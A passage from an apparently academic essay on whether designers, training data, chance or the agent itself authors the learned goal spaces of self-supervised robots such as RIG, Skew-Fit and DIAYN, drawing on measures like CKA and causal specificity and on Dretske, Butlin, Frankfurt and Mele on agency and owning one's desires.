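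A linear fit ignores stretching, which matters in a system like RIG because the reward depends on latent distance. Suppose encoder A gives the arm and the puck the same range, and encoder B shrinks the puck's range to a tenth. A linear fit predicts each code perfectly from the other. But suppose one variation of a picture moves the arm by 0.3 and another moves the puck by 1, both in A's units. The variation with the moved arm is closer to the original under A (0.3 against 1), while the one with the moved puck is closer under B (0.1 against 0.3). The experimenter can repeat this comparison for thousands of triples and count how often the encoders agree on which variation is closer. Unrelated encoders would agree about half the time.

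*Linear centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is a single score that is also sensitive to stretching. Let each row of X be encoder A's code for one picture and each row of Y be encoder B's code for the same picture, with the average code subtracted. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the codes differ only by a rotation or an overall change of scale. In the example it is 0.71, assuming that the arm and the puck vary independently and by equal amounts in A.

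A third way to compare the robots is by the goals they can reach. The experimenter gives both robots the same list of target puck positions and records which ones each robot reaches reliably. If one reaches 60 positions, the other reaches 50 and they have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 out of 70, or 57%. The overlap depends on the whole system, including the policy, so a low overlap doesn't show that the encoders differ.

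All three comparisons depend on which pictures or positions the experimenter chooses for the test. If none of these has the puck near the left edge, the experimenter won't notice the gap there.

### Measuring causes in bits

Philosophers of biology have used *causal specificity* to compare DNA with the other causes of a protein's sequence. A cause is specific to the extent that setting it to different values produces different effects. For example, a dimmer controls a lamp's brightness more specifically than an on/off switch does. One proposed measure of specificity is the mutual information between the cause and the effect when an experimenter sets the cause.

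Suppose she tries two objectives and two recorded histories in all four combinations, each equally likely. The letters in the table stand for the resulting goal spaces.

| Pattern | Objective 1, history 1 | Objective 1, history 2 | Objective 2, history 1 | Objective 2, history 2 | Bits for objective | Bits for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the objective matters | A | A | B | B | 1 | 0 |
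| Every combination differs | A | B | C | D | 1 | 1 |
| Each cause reverses the other's effect | A | B | B | A | 0 | 0 |

In the first pattern, A and B are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the space is 1 bit. Knowing the objective removes all of it, and knowing the history removes none. In the second, four spaces are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing either the objective or the history removes 1 bit.

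In the third pattern, neither the objective nor the history is informative alone, but together they determine the goal space completely. An experimenter who averaged over objectives would conclude that history made no difference. Measuring the effect of history separately for each objective avoids this mistake, and here it gives 1 bit for both objectives.

The figures also depend on which alternatives she tries and how often she uses each. If she tries two objectives and four histories, and each of the eight combinations produces a different space, history scores 2 bits and the objective still scores 1. If she instead tries two nearly identical histories, history may score 0. In the first pattern, using the second objective only 10% of the time would reduce the objective's score from 1 bit to 0.47.

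A claim such as "history explains two-thirds of the goal space" is therefore incomplete without a list of the alternatives. So is the claim by Locatello and colleagues that the seed accounted for 41% of disentanglement, since a wider range of VAE variants would probably have lowered that share. The histories the robot produces when the designers run it repeatedly form a natural range, but objectives have no equally natural range because the designers could have chosen almost anything.

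The example also assumes that two spaces are either the same or different. Real encoders almost always differ slightly, so a strict comparison of one run per combination would produce the second pattern almost every time. The experimenter has to decide how different two spaces must be to count as distinct, and the variation among baseline runs is a reasonable threshold.

Bourrat's *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity* argues that causal specificity covers at least two concepts and that information-theoretic measures have mostly captured one of them. Variation of information is the uncertainty about the effect given the cause plus the uncertainty about the cause given the effect. It is 0 if each setting of the cause always produces the same effect and no other setting produces that effect. With the objective as the cause, it is 0 bits in the first pattern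 and 1 bit in the second, where each objective can lead to two different spaces. Mutual information is 1 bit in both patterns, so it doesn't distinguish them.

### The nearest existing evidence

None of the studies discussed here reports varying all five sources and comparing the resulting spaces, but several cover part of this comparison.

Péré and colleagues varied the learning algorithm in a setting where the arm's history could not affect the goal space. They made the training pictures by placing an object at random within a square, and left the arm out. They trained five kinds of algorithm on these pictures, including a VAE, a plain autoencoder and principal component analysis, a much older linear method. A simulated seven-jointed arm then practised with each learned space. It moved a ball in one environment, and moved and turned an arrow in the other.

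Four of the five algorithms matched or beat an engineered goal space on how evenly the arm's results covered the possible outcomes, over five runs each. The exception was a VAE with an extra transformation meant to handle variables such as angles. These results suggest that the choice of algorithm often makes little difference to exploration. But the score measures where the object ended up, so the four spaces may have represented the object quite differently.

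The arm often explored better with a ten-dimensional latent space than with a two-dimensional one, even though the ball's position has only two dimensions. Péré and colleagues attribute this to the pictures covering the whole square while the arm could reach only the disc inside it. The extra dimensions increased the share of goals that the arm couldn't reach, and attempting those goals pushed the ball towards the edge of the disc. The designers' choices of pictures and number of dimensions therefore jointly affected what the arm practised.

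*Curiosity Driven Exploration of Learned Disentangled Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2018) came closer to changing a single source. It compared an ordinary VAE with a β-VAE, which gives the penalty a higher weight to encourage disentangled codes. Both learned from pictures of two balls in random positions. The simulated arm could grasp one ball, while the other moved on its own as a distraction.

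They also divided each latent space into modules of two numbers. The arm usually chose its next goal from modules in which it was making progress, but 10% of the time it chose a module at random. With the β-VAE, it soon concentrated on the modules for the ball it could move, and it explored about as well as with engineered features. With the ordinary VAE, every module mixed information about the two balls, progress fluctuated at random, and dividing the space made exploration worse.

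The objective therefore had a large effect, at least on exploration. The arm's own practice determined which modules it used but not what they contained, because the encoder was already fixed.

Laversanne-Finot and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method, but they reused the same trained encoders across trials to keep variation between encoders out of the comparison. The trials therefore don't show how much the outcome would change with a newly trained β-VAE. The seed strongly affected disentanglement in Locatello and colleagues' experiment, so part of the difference between methods could come from an encoder that happened to turn out well.

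### Spaces that grow during exploration

In *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2020), the agent learns its goal space from its own discoveries. It explores Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules turn a starting pattern into blobs, stripes or spirals. The agent sets the rules and the starting pattern, runs the system for 200 steps and encodes the final picture. To pursue a goal, it takes the past settings whose result came closest to it and changes them slightly.

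Etcheverry's team first tested five fixed goal spaces, three designed by hand and two learned in advance. The agent's patterns were varied when measured in the space it was using, but much less varied when measured in the other four. One space was meant to capture texture in general, but the agent filled it with vertical stripes of different widths. Even a measure of variety can therefore favour the goal space it resembles, which is a problem for any comparison based on reachable goals.

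They then trained a single VAE during exploration, updating it after every 100 patterns and giving recent discoveries extra weight. Using CKA to compare its codes at different stages, they found that the codes stopped changing after about 200 of the 5,000 patterns in each run. The first 1,000 patterns in every run came from random settings, so the VAE had apparently settled before the agent pursued its first goal. By this measure, the agent's goals had almost no effect on the goal space, although the program allowed them to influence it through the discoveries they led to.

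Their alternative, HOLMES, starts with one small VAE and adds more. When a VAE stops improving, the program freezes it, sorts its patterns into two groups and gives each group a new VAE. After 11 splits there are 23 VAEs, and their codes differ greatly. The agent's discoveries determine which groups fill up and when they split, so its history can shape the space more. The designers still set the rule for splitting and the maximum number of splits.

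Etcheverry and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten seeds, but they compared codes between VAEs within a hierarchy. This comparison shows that HOLMES learns several different ways of describing patterns, but not that a different history would have led to different ones. A yoked control would be a straightforward way to test that. The experimenter could record the patterns from one run and give them, in the same order, to a second hierarchy with new starting weights. If the second hierarchy resembled the first much more than it resembled hierarchies grown from other runs, the greater resemblance would have to come from the shared patterns.

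A person can also influence this history. In another experiment, a program simulated a user who preferred one of two broad types of pattern. After each split, it scored the new groups by how many patterns of the preferred type they contained, and the agent explored high-scoring groups more often. Eleven rounds of scoring were enough to increase the variety of patterns of that type that the agent found. Because the VAEs kept training on the patterns the agent found, the user's preferences could affect the goal space as well as the choice of goals.

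### Whether the seed matters for skills

Eysenbach and colleagues reported that the random seed made little difference to DIAYN. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) give a theoretical reason why it might matter. They show that DIAYN's discrimination objective is a convex function of the share of time a skill spends in each state. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, so an algorithm trying to maximize it will climb whichever side it starts on, even if the other side is higher.

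For example, suppose skill 2 is fixed and keeps the puck on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. Skill 1 is least distinctive if it does the same. If skill 1 starts at 80% left, small improvements lead it to 100% left, where its divergence from the average of the two skills is 0.16 nats. If it starts at 60% left, they lead it to 100% right, which is a better result because its divergence is 0.43 nats.

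If skill 2 then trains too, it moves to the opposite side in both cases, and the skills end up perfectly distinguishable. The two cases end with equal scores but with the skills on swapped sides. Eysenbach and colleagues' plots would not show this difference.

Zahavy and colleagues are cautious about what their proof implies in practice, because random updates may help training escape poor solutions and all the local maxima may be close to the best one. They call the result an observation about DIAYN's optimization problem that needs more study. They also find that a different approach, training a set of policies to do well under the worst possible reward, doesn't guarantee variety, because a single policy can sometimes achieve the best possible score.

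Researchers could test whether the seed changes what a particular robot can do or only renames its skills. They could train DIAYN with many seeds and compare which states each set of skills reaches, with and without the labels. If the sets still reach different states when the labels are ignored, the seed has changed what the robot can do.

### Who produces the data

Without the full comparison, the source of the training data gives a rough idea of how much an agent could have contributed to its goal space.

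| Source of the data | Examples | The agent's possible part |
|---|---|---|
| Designers | Péré and colleagues; Laversanne-Finot and colleagues | None, because the space is finished before the agent acts |
| A random policy | RIG's first encoder | Its body and surroundings affect what it sees, but its goals do not |
| A policy pursuing its own goals or skills | RIG after retraining, Skew-Fit, DIAYN, CSF, HOLMES | What it has learned to do affects what it learns from next |

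An agent's place in the bottom row shows only that its history could have affected its goal space. Etcheverry and colleagues' single VAE is in that row because of its design, but its codes hardly changed after the random phase. In theory, Skew-Fit's final goal distribution doesn't depend on the robot's early practice either.

A fairly small experiment could test how much history matters for the puck robot. Training one encoder for each combination of four recorded practice runs, two objectives and four sets of starting weights would give 32 encoders, and only the recordings would require time on the robot. This would measure the direct effects of the recorded history, the objective and the starting weights. Measuring the total effects would take more robot time, because the robot would have to act under each change so that the effects on its behaviour were included.

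## Judging authorship by what explains the goal space

An experiment on the puck robot might find that the designers' objective and the robot's own pushes both changed its goal space. Two people could accept every measurement and still disagree about who authored the goal space, because they disagree about which causes make someone an author. The designers are the obvious candidates, since they built the system and started it running.

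### The designer argument

The argument for the designers goes as follows:

1. Whoever fixes the procedure that produces a thing is its author.
2. The designers fix the procedure that produces the learned goal space, because they fix the architecture and the objective.
3. Therefore, the designers are the authors of the learned goal space.

The designers do fix the architecture and the objective, but training also needs pictures and random numbers. If F is the training procedure, D the pictures and r the random numbers, the resulting goal space is

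G = F(D, r).

The learning algorithm F does not determine the goal space G without the data D. The argument for crediting the designers with G therefore works best for the experiments of Péré and colleagues, who supplied the pictures as well as the algorithm. Once RIG starts retraining its encoder, D depends on what the robot arm has done and how the puck moved.

Fixing a procedure does not make someone the author of everything it produces. A camera manufacturer fixes the procedure that turns light into a photograph, but the photographer is the author of the picture. So designers who chose the arm, the table and the rule for exploring don't author the goal space merely because the robot's pictures come out of their procedure too. This holds even for a simulated robot, where running the same program with the same seed can reproduce the same goal space exactly. Someone defending the designers'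 authorship could answer that the photographer chose where to point the camera, but that concedes that whoever supplies the input can be the author. The robot supplies its encoder's input, though without anything like a photographer's intentions.

The claim would also deny authorship to anyone who learned in a way that other people had set up. A composer's teachers chose her exercises and the standards by which they corrected her, so they, or their own teachers before them, would have authored the musical ambitions she formed at the conservatory. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin points out that all real learning originates in natural selection or in the design of artifacts by intelligent agents. This implies that no learner would count as an author if authors had to design their own way of learning.

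The defender might answer that humans author their own goals and robots don't, because people design robots and natural selection isn't a person. But suppose parents could choose the genes that affect how their daughter learns. On this view, the parents would have authored everything she came to want, while a girl who had the same genes by chance would have authored her own wants. The parents' choice doesn't seem enough to make that difference.

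Alan Turing proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it, in a passage that Buckner (2023) quotes in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. Turing compared the child's brain to a newly bought notebook. A VAE's architecture and objective have a large effect on what its latent space contains, unlike a notebook, which hardly affects what people write in it. The VAE's designers therefore have a stronger claim to the latent space than a notebook seller has to what customers write.

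### Fixing the range of possible spaces

A better argument for the designers' authorship is that they determine which goal spaces the system could ever have. Each setting of a network's weights, w, gives a different encoder, φ_w. The architecture determines the set of these encoders, and training can only produce encoders in that set.

The form of the goals also limits their range. A RIG goal corresponds to a single still picture, so the robot can't learn the goal of keeping the puck moving, however much it practices. DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time. If the state records only the puck's position, "left corner, then right corner" and "right corner, then left corner" can't be different goals, because both involve the same states.

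A small example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the encoder receives the puck's position (x, y), measured from its average, and has to compress it to one number,

c = x cos θ + y sin θ.

Training chooses the angle θ so that a decoder can rebuild the position from c as accurately as possible. If x and y vary independently, with standard deviations σ_x and σ_y, the average squared error is

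σ_x² sin² θ + σ_y² cos² θ.

One robot has mostly pushed the puck sideways, so σ_x is 20 cm and σ_y is 5 cm. The error is 25 cm² if the code records x (θ = 0°) and 400 cm² if it records y (θ = 90°), so training produces a code that records x. A second robot has mostly pushed the puck forward and back, so the figures are reversed and its code records y. The first robot can aim for "10 cm to the right" but cannot represent "10 cm forward", and the reverse is true of the second.

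The designers explain why neither robot can set a goal for both coordinates, and the pushes explain why one robot has x and the other has y. As with causal specificity, the answer depends on which alternatives we compare.

Fixing the range of goal spaces a robot could learn amounts to choosing one if the range contains only one, or if training would reach the same one whatever the robot did. Otherwise, it usually doesn't. For example, a typewriter with 50 keys can produce 50^2000 different pages of 2,000 characters. Its manufacturer fixed that range but doesn't choose which page gets written.

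A restaurant menu also fixes a range of options, but a diner who orders soup is not its author, because the chef worked out every dish on the menu. A typewriter's manufacturer, by contrast, never considered any particular page. Designers who wrote three goal spaces and let the robot pick one would be like the chef. The designers of a VAE are closer to the typewriter's manufacturer, although their objective strongly favours some codes, such as those that record whatever covers the most pixels.

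### Dretske on learning and design

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps explain why the code records x rather than y. In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004), he describes a *triggering cause* as an event that comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A *structuring cause* is whatever makes the trigger have that effect. In his example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

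*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference with a thermostat connected to a garage door. On a warm day, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. The heat triggers the opening, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat controls the door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or connected them as a joke.

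In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske used structuring causes to separate learning from design. An engineer wires up a thermostat because she knows that the strip's curve indicates the temperature. What the strip indicates helps explain the wiring, but only through what she knows about it. In a case of learning, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. From the start, some state in its brain indicates the light but doesn't make the rat press the lever. After enough rewards, that state comes to control the pressing because pressing brings food only when the light is on, and nobody has to know which brain state it is for this to happen.

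For Dretske, the rat's brain state now *represents* the light, because it gained control of the movement by indicating the light. A system's own representations can therefore explain behaviour it has learned, whereas behaviour that was built in is explained by appeal to the designer.

Dretske did not think this helped machines. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he held that even the most sophisticated computers, unlike people, lack something essential to rational agents. Butlin reports that Dretske later ruled out genuine artificial intelligence because he thought nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks. A robot such as RIG's is a product of both design and learning, so Dretske's contrast between the two has to apply to its parts separately.

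One of the two connections RIG learns is in its policy, which links the value of a latent number to an action. This closely resembles the rat's case. The number comes to control the arm because it correlates with the puck's position and pushing in response to it brings the puck nearer to the goal. No engineer needs to know which latent number tracks the puck.

The VAE's encoder also learns which latent number to assign to each picture, but for a different reason. A number comes to track the puck because this helps the decoder rebuild the picture. The robot's pushes determine which pictures are available, but whether a push succeeded doesn't affect the VAE's loss. Dretske's account therefore explains how the robot uses its goals better than it explains what the goals are.

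Dretske's distinction also leaves the designers among the structuring causes. Suppose a thermostat tries ten wires in turn and keeps the one that cools the house most. The engineer's design explains why it searches and why it selects for cooling, while the layout of the house explains why it ended up controlling the garage door. Anyone who wants a single author for the connection has to decide which of these matters more, and Dretske's theory doesn't rank them.

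### Objections to Dretske

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991), as Butlin reports it, the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned why learning should have a special status, arguing that it was unclear why evolution or design could not establish the same connections. Suppose engineers copy a trained robot's weights into a new robot. The two behave identically, although only the first has practised. This is a serious objection if we are asking what the robots can do, but less so if we are asking where their goals came from. The first robot's practice explains the second robot's goal space, so the second has no claim to authorship on causal grounds.

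*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to Dretske, suggests that people could load a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular, predictable representational properties. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the robot's arm from the images. The encoder still had to learn the object's coordinates, but they had arranged the training so that it would learn little else. Even if the codes count as the robot's own representations, the designers' choices explain much of what the codes represent.

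What a learned code represents can also be unclear. Lockery and Stich note that one thing can indicate many others. For example, a wide tree ring may indicate both vigorous growth and heavy rain. Similarly, if the arm is always beside the puck after a successful push, one latent number will indicate the position of both. Dretske tried to settle such cases by considering the function a state acquired through learning as well as what it indicates. In *Indication and Adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith argues that this combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

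Other critics, as Figdor recounts in *Can Mental Representations Be Triggering Causes?* (2003), objected that Dretske explained only why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, not how the content of a mental state helps to cause one particular movement. This objection matters less for authorship, which concerns why the robot has these goals at all. Lockery and Stich's own criticism is that the theory fits animal conditioning well but is a poor model of human thought. If they are right, meeting Dretske's standard shows at most that a robot is comparable to a conditioned rat.

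### Functions and goals

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, learns to give the label "panda" because a certain internal pattern correlates with pandas. It therefore qualifies as an agent under those conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue anything. The heart also does something useful without being an agent. Butlin says both have *functions* but no *goals*.

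He proposes that an agent must learn to select outputs for their *instrumental value*, meaning their contribution to success over a whole episode. The learning process has to use information about how outputs affect later inputs. AlexNet can't do this because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. A reinforcement learner can learn to accept a small loss now in order to reach a better state later. For example, the puck robot moves its arm away from its target position to fetch the puck.

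Butlin sets unsupervised learning aside, but his reasoning extends to a VAE. A VAE is trained by comparing each rebuilt picture with the original, and the training doesn't depend on which picture comes next. The encoder's function is therefore to record what varies between pictures, and it has no goals. But the policy learns from the consequences of its actions, so RIG is an agent that pursues goals supplied by a part of itself that isn't an agent.

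In DIAYN, by contrast, instrumental learning helps to determine what the goals are as well as how the agent reaches them. The discriminator learns much as AlexNet does, by matching states to known labels. But which states it learns to label as skill 7 depends on where the policy goes when it runs skill 7, and the policy chooses its actions partly for the recognisable states they lead to later.

Butlin also holds that a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its outputs. By this standard, RIG's robot had not yet performed any actions when it acquired its first goal space, because its arm was still moving at random. If engineers freeze the system after training, it remains an agent, because its past learning still explains what it does. But a network trained only to copy the agent's actions from examples would not be an agent, even if it behaved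 identically.

Something can also persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin cites the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The gap at the left edge of the puck robot's goal space could persist similarly if the robot never practises there. The robot's history would then explain the gap, but the gap would serve no purpose for the robot.

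### Where the agent ends and training begins

Butlin follows the usual convention of placing the reward function in the environment. In RIG, the encoder computes the reward, so this convention oddly puts the encoder, and the goal space with it, outside the agent. The robot's influence on its goal space then counts as influence on part of its environment, though the boundary between agent and environment could be drawn differently.

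| What counts as the agent | Encoder | Training objective | What the agent contributes to the goal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Outside | Outside | The pictures that result from its actions |
| Policy, encoder and rule for drawing goals | Inside | Outside | Those pictures, and whatever the encoder makes of them |
| The whole system, including the program that trains it | Inside | Inside | All of the above, plus the preferences built into the objective |

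Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no choice of boundary between an agent and its surroundings is simply correct. They start from a standard account in which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior decision, and they call these decisions together a *reference frame*. For the boundary, they cite Jiang's example of a reinforcement learner built from a neural network, where the agent could be all of the network's layers and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The choice can change some important quantities, including the optimal policy.

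The puck robot's random number generator may have produced a lucky first push that gave the robot's goal space a lasting bias. If so, the bias came from within the agent if we count the generator as part of it, and from chance if we don't.

Abel and colleagues make a similar case for the other conditions. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Anyone can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having the goal of 20°C, so a further principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. A frozen policy responds differently to different states but never changes its response to the same state, so whether it adapts depends on which of these counts as adapting. Butlin counts frozen systems as agents because of their past, while Abel and colleagues hold that whether they are agents depends on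 the frame.

They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical. They don't define reference frames mathematically or settle how to choose one, though they suggest that a frame's power to predict or explain might be a reason to prefer it.

As with Agent57, moving the boundary doesn't change the program. But counting β, the weight of the VAE's penalty, as part of the agent would credit the agent with a number that Nair and colleagues chose. The most useful frame for judging authorship therefore keeps the designers' settings separate from the robot's movements. Motor commands pass from the agent to the world under all three boundaries in the table, so the history of action depends fairly little on which boundary we choose. Whether to credit the robot or chance for a random movement depends more on that choice.

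### What the designers foresaw

People often give designers more credit for results they expected than for surprises. Butlin mentions a related idea from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, that an autonomous system has some independence from its designers' knowledge. By this standard, designers authored whatever they could predict and meant to produce.

Judging authorship by what explains the goal space works well in some cases. Wang and colleagues wanted goals about objects and got them by removing the arm. Eysenbach and colleagues knew that DIAYN's skills would be distinguishable, but their objective didn't specify that one would be a backflip. Pong and colleagues' theorem about Skew-Fit predicts how the goals will be spread but not which states will be valid, so it falls between these cases.

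But foresight depends on what people happen to know. Suppose the designers run DIAYN in a simulator, are surprised by the skills, and then rerun the same program with the same seed. They can now predict every skill. If authorship depended on prediction, they would have authored the second agent's skills but not the first's, although both agents moved and learned in the same way. A weather forecaster also predicts rain without authoring it, so prediction without influence isn't enough.

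Designers can also influence a goal space without predicting it. The choice of a pixel-based loss explains why a VAE gives the arm more room than the puck, even if nobody intended it to. Designers also often look at the results before deciding what to keep. Nair and colleagues chose β this way, much as a painter might fling paint at a canvas and keep the attempts she likes. Selecting results gives designers a claim to authorship even when they could not have described those results in advance. Foresight seems more relevant to responsibility. A designer who knows that an agent will learn to enter a hazard is more responsible than one who could not have known.

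### When the space mirrors the environment

Perhaps a learned goal space has no author. The shape of a plaster cast of a footprint is determined by the foot, not by the person who pours the plaster. Similarly, if every adequate encoder trained on any varied set of pushes learned to represent the same puck positions, the table and the puck would explain that result better than any robot or engineer would. The proof that CSF can recover the environment's true variables describes an ideal case of this kind.

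For simulated robots, though, people also wrote the environment. If the designers program a room with four corners and the agent learns four corner goals, the goals reflect the designers' work. A robot at a real table is a better case, because the designers control less of what happens there.

Even if a goal space reflected the environment perfectly, the environment wouldn't explain everything about it. RIG's reward depends on which positions count as close together, and the pictures don't determine that. The environment also contains shadows, scratches and the position of the arm, and nothing on the table makes the puck's position a target and the shadow's a distraction. Similarly, a surveyor doesn't decide the shape of a coastline, but someone has to decide that the map should show the coast instead of the soil. The "no author" view is therefore much more convincing for the list of possible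 situations than for the rule about when the agent has reached one.

### Verdicts on RIG, Skew-Fit and DIAYN

The designers authored all three systems' goal spaces if authorship belongs to whoever fixed the procedure, but by that standard teachers also author their students' ambitions. If authorship belongs to whoever fixed the range, the designers are responsible for the form of the goals in all three systems, but for particular contents only where training would have produced them anyway. The other standards distinguish more between the systems.

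| Standard | RIG | Skew-Fit | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rather than design, after Dretske | The robot's learning explains how it uses goals, and affects their contents only through its pictures | As for RIG, with extra weight on rare pictures | The agent's learning explains both the use and the contents of its goals |
| Instrumental learning, after Butlin | An agent pursues goals from an encoder that only has a function | As for RIG | Instrumental learning helps to set the goals |
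| Designers' foresight | Designers, for goals about the scene in view | Designers, for the final spread of goals | Designers, only for the fact that the skills differ |
| Mirroring the environment | Nobody for the possible puck positions, but designers for much of what counts as close | Nobody for which states become goals, though the spread depends on coordinates | Weak, because the same environment allows many sets of skills |
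| History of action | No role for the robot's goals in the first encoder, but possibly some after retraining | Affects the order of learning, and the final spread only if training stops early | Could decide between equally good sets of skills |

The designers have the best overall claim to authorship of RIG's goal space. They chose the kind of goal, the camera's view and the measure of success, and they finish training the first encoder before the robot pursues any goals. When the encoder is retrained, the robot's practice may also shape what the space contains, and its influence could be large if the robot leaves part of the table unexplored.

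With Skew-Fit, the robot does more during training, since it keeps finding the states that become its next goals. But the better the method works, the less the robot's particular path affects the final distribution of goals, so a fully successful robot comes closer to discovering its goal space than to authoring it.

DIAYN's agent has the strongest claim to authorship of the three, because its behaviour and goals develop together and the objective leaves many outcomes equally good. This claim is still untested, and the random seed may explain the differences between agents as well as their histories do. Steering the agents' early movements, as in the test proposed for the puck robot, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the direction of steering predicted which skills the agents learned, their histories would explain something that the objective and the room did not determine.

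## Judging authorship by whether the agent can make the goals its own

Even if an experiment showed that a DIAYN agent's early movements explained everything about its skills that the objective and the room left open, the agent might still be unable to object to any of those skills or care about them. A goal can also come from outside and still be a person's own, as with the child who kept building a tower after her tutor left. And a person can have a desire that comes from inside but isn't their own in this sense. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, describes a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so.

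Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own. The accounts below were written about people, often to settle questions of free will or moral responsibility, so they need some adapting before they apply to robots.

### Endorsing one's own desires

Watson's collection includes *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt begins with the fact that people have both *first-order desires*, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, and *second-order desires*, which are desires to have some first-order desire. For example, a doctor might want to crave a drug, so that he understands his addicted patients, without wanting to take it. If he also wanted the craving to move him to take it, he would have a *second-order volition*.

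Frankfurt compares three addicts who all have irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict wants his desire to stay off the drug to win, so he can say that the force moving him to take it is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks he has made the craving his own, even though he can't resist it. The third addict is a *wanton*, someone with no second-order volitions. He may plan cleverly to get the drug and may also want to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire wins.

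By this standard, a desire can be someone's own wherever it came from. Frankfurt allows that another person might have deliberately addicted the willing addict, and that both people could then be fully responsible for his taking the drug. If the same holds for robots, a robot could own its goals even if its designers caused all of them.

Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. Someone who doesn't care which of his first-order desires wins might not care which of his second-order desires wins either, and adding a third order would only repeat the problem. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the desire at the stopping point has a special connection to the person.

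Watson prefers to distinguish wanting something from valuing it. A person's values are the aims and principles that he would defend, when calm, as part of a good life. The squash player wants to hit his opponent but doesn't value doing so. Watson adds that people usually ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. By his account, a robot would need a standard of worth separate from whatever drives its actions, but it would not need goals about its goals.

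Manipulation is a problem for both accounts. The philosopher Taylor Cyr gives the example of someone brainwashed into thinking a terrible act is the best thing to do. This person could fully endorse the desire to do it and still seem unfree. Watson raises the same worry about the citizens of *Brave New World*, and he admits in a footnote that it applies to his own theory too.

### Accepting how a desire was formed

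One response to manipulation is to consider how a desire developed. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) proposes three conditions, which *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes in full. The first is that the person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. The second is that her lack of resistance didn't result from anything that inhibits self-reflection. The third is that her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

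This allows a good deal of outside influence. Christman argues that for any way of forming choices that seems to undermine autonomy, one can imagine a person who wants her choices formed that way. If she wants this autonomously, he thinks the choices are still hers. But he denies that coherent desires are enough for autonomy, because someone could manipulate a person's whole life into a coherent pattern.

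*Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993), a reply to Mele, extends the model from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, which makes it easier to apply to a whole goal space. Christman also acknowledges two problems. What a person would have done if she had reflected may depend on irrelevant accidents, and her opinion of a desire may differ from her opinion of how it developed. For example, someone may love playing the piano but hate the methods her teacher used. By the test as written, her love of the piano might not count as her own, which seems wrong.

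A desire can also form acceptably and later escape the person's control. According to Mele, Christman agreed in correspondence that the person must be minimally rational now as well as when the desire developed.

### Implanted values

In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) imagines an exceptionally kind person who worked hard to become that way. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for what she does, even if she now endorses it completely.

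His proposed condition covers only cases much like this one. The person's old values must have ruled out even a desire for the act, and she must have been responsible for having those values. The manipulation must be recent, sudden and without her consent. It must also leave her either unable to act otherwise on purpose or able to do so only because of other implanted values. The condition is *negative* because it excludes a certain kind of history without requiring any particular one.

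Mele stops there because of beings like Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult who already has beliefs, desires and values. She can drop any of her values, immediately if necessary. Mele isn't sure that such a being is possible. But if she is, he sees no reason why the values she starts with couldn't be her own, even though she hasn't done anything yet.

Frankfurt rejects even the negative condition. In passages that Mele quotes, he says that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire and it fits with the rest of her psychology, it makes no difference how she came to have it. On this view, the kind person's new values would be her own by the next morning. Mele relies on the intuition that this can't be right, and admits that some readers may ultimately reject that intuition.

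The case of Athena matters for robots because it separates the question of whether an agent owns its goals from the question of what caused them. A robot running on weights copied from another robot did not produce its goal space, but if it could examine and drop those goals, it might own them as fully as Athena owns hers. The robot's later history might also matter. Most theorists who think history is relevant look at how a desire originated, but *Autonomy and History* (Weimer, 2014) discusses Mikhail Valdman's alternative, which depends on what happens to the desire afterwards.

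### Applying the tests to RIG, Skew-Fit and DIAYN

These accounts suggest three questions about an artificial agent. Can it represent its goal space as a whole? Can it assess that space by a standard other than the training objective? Can it revise the space or decline a goal as a result?

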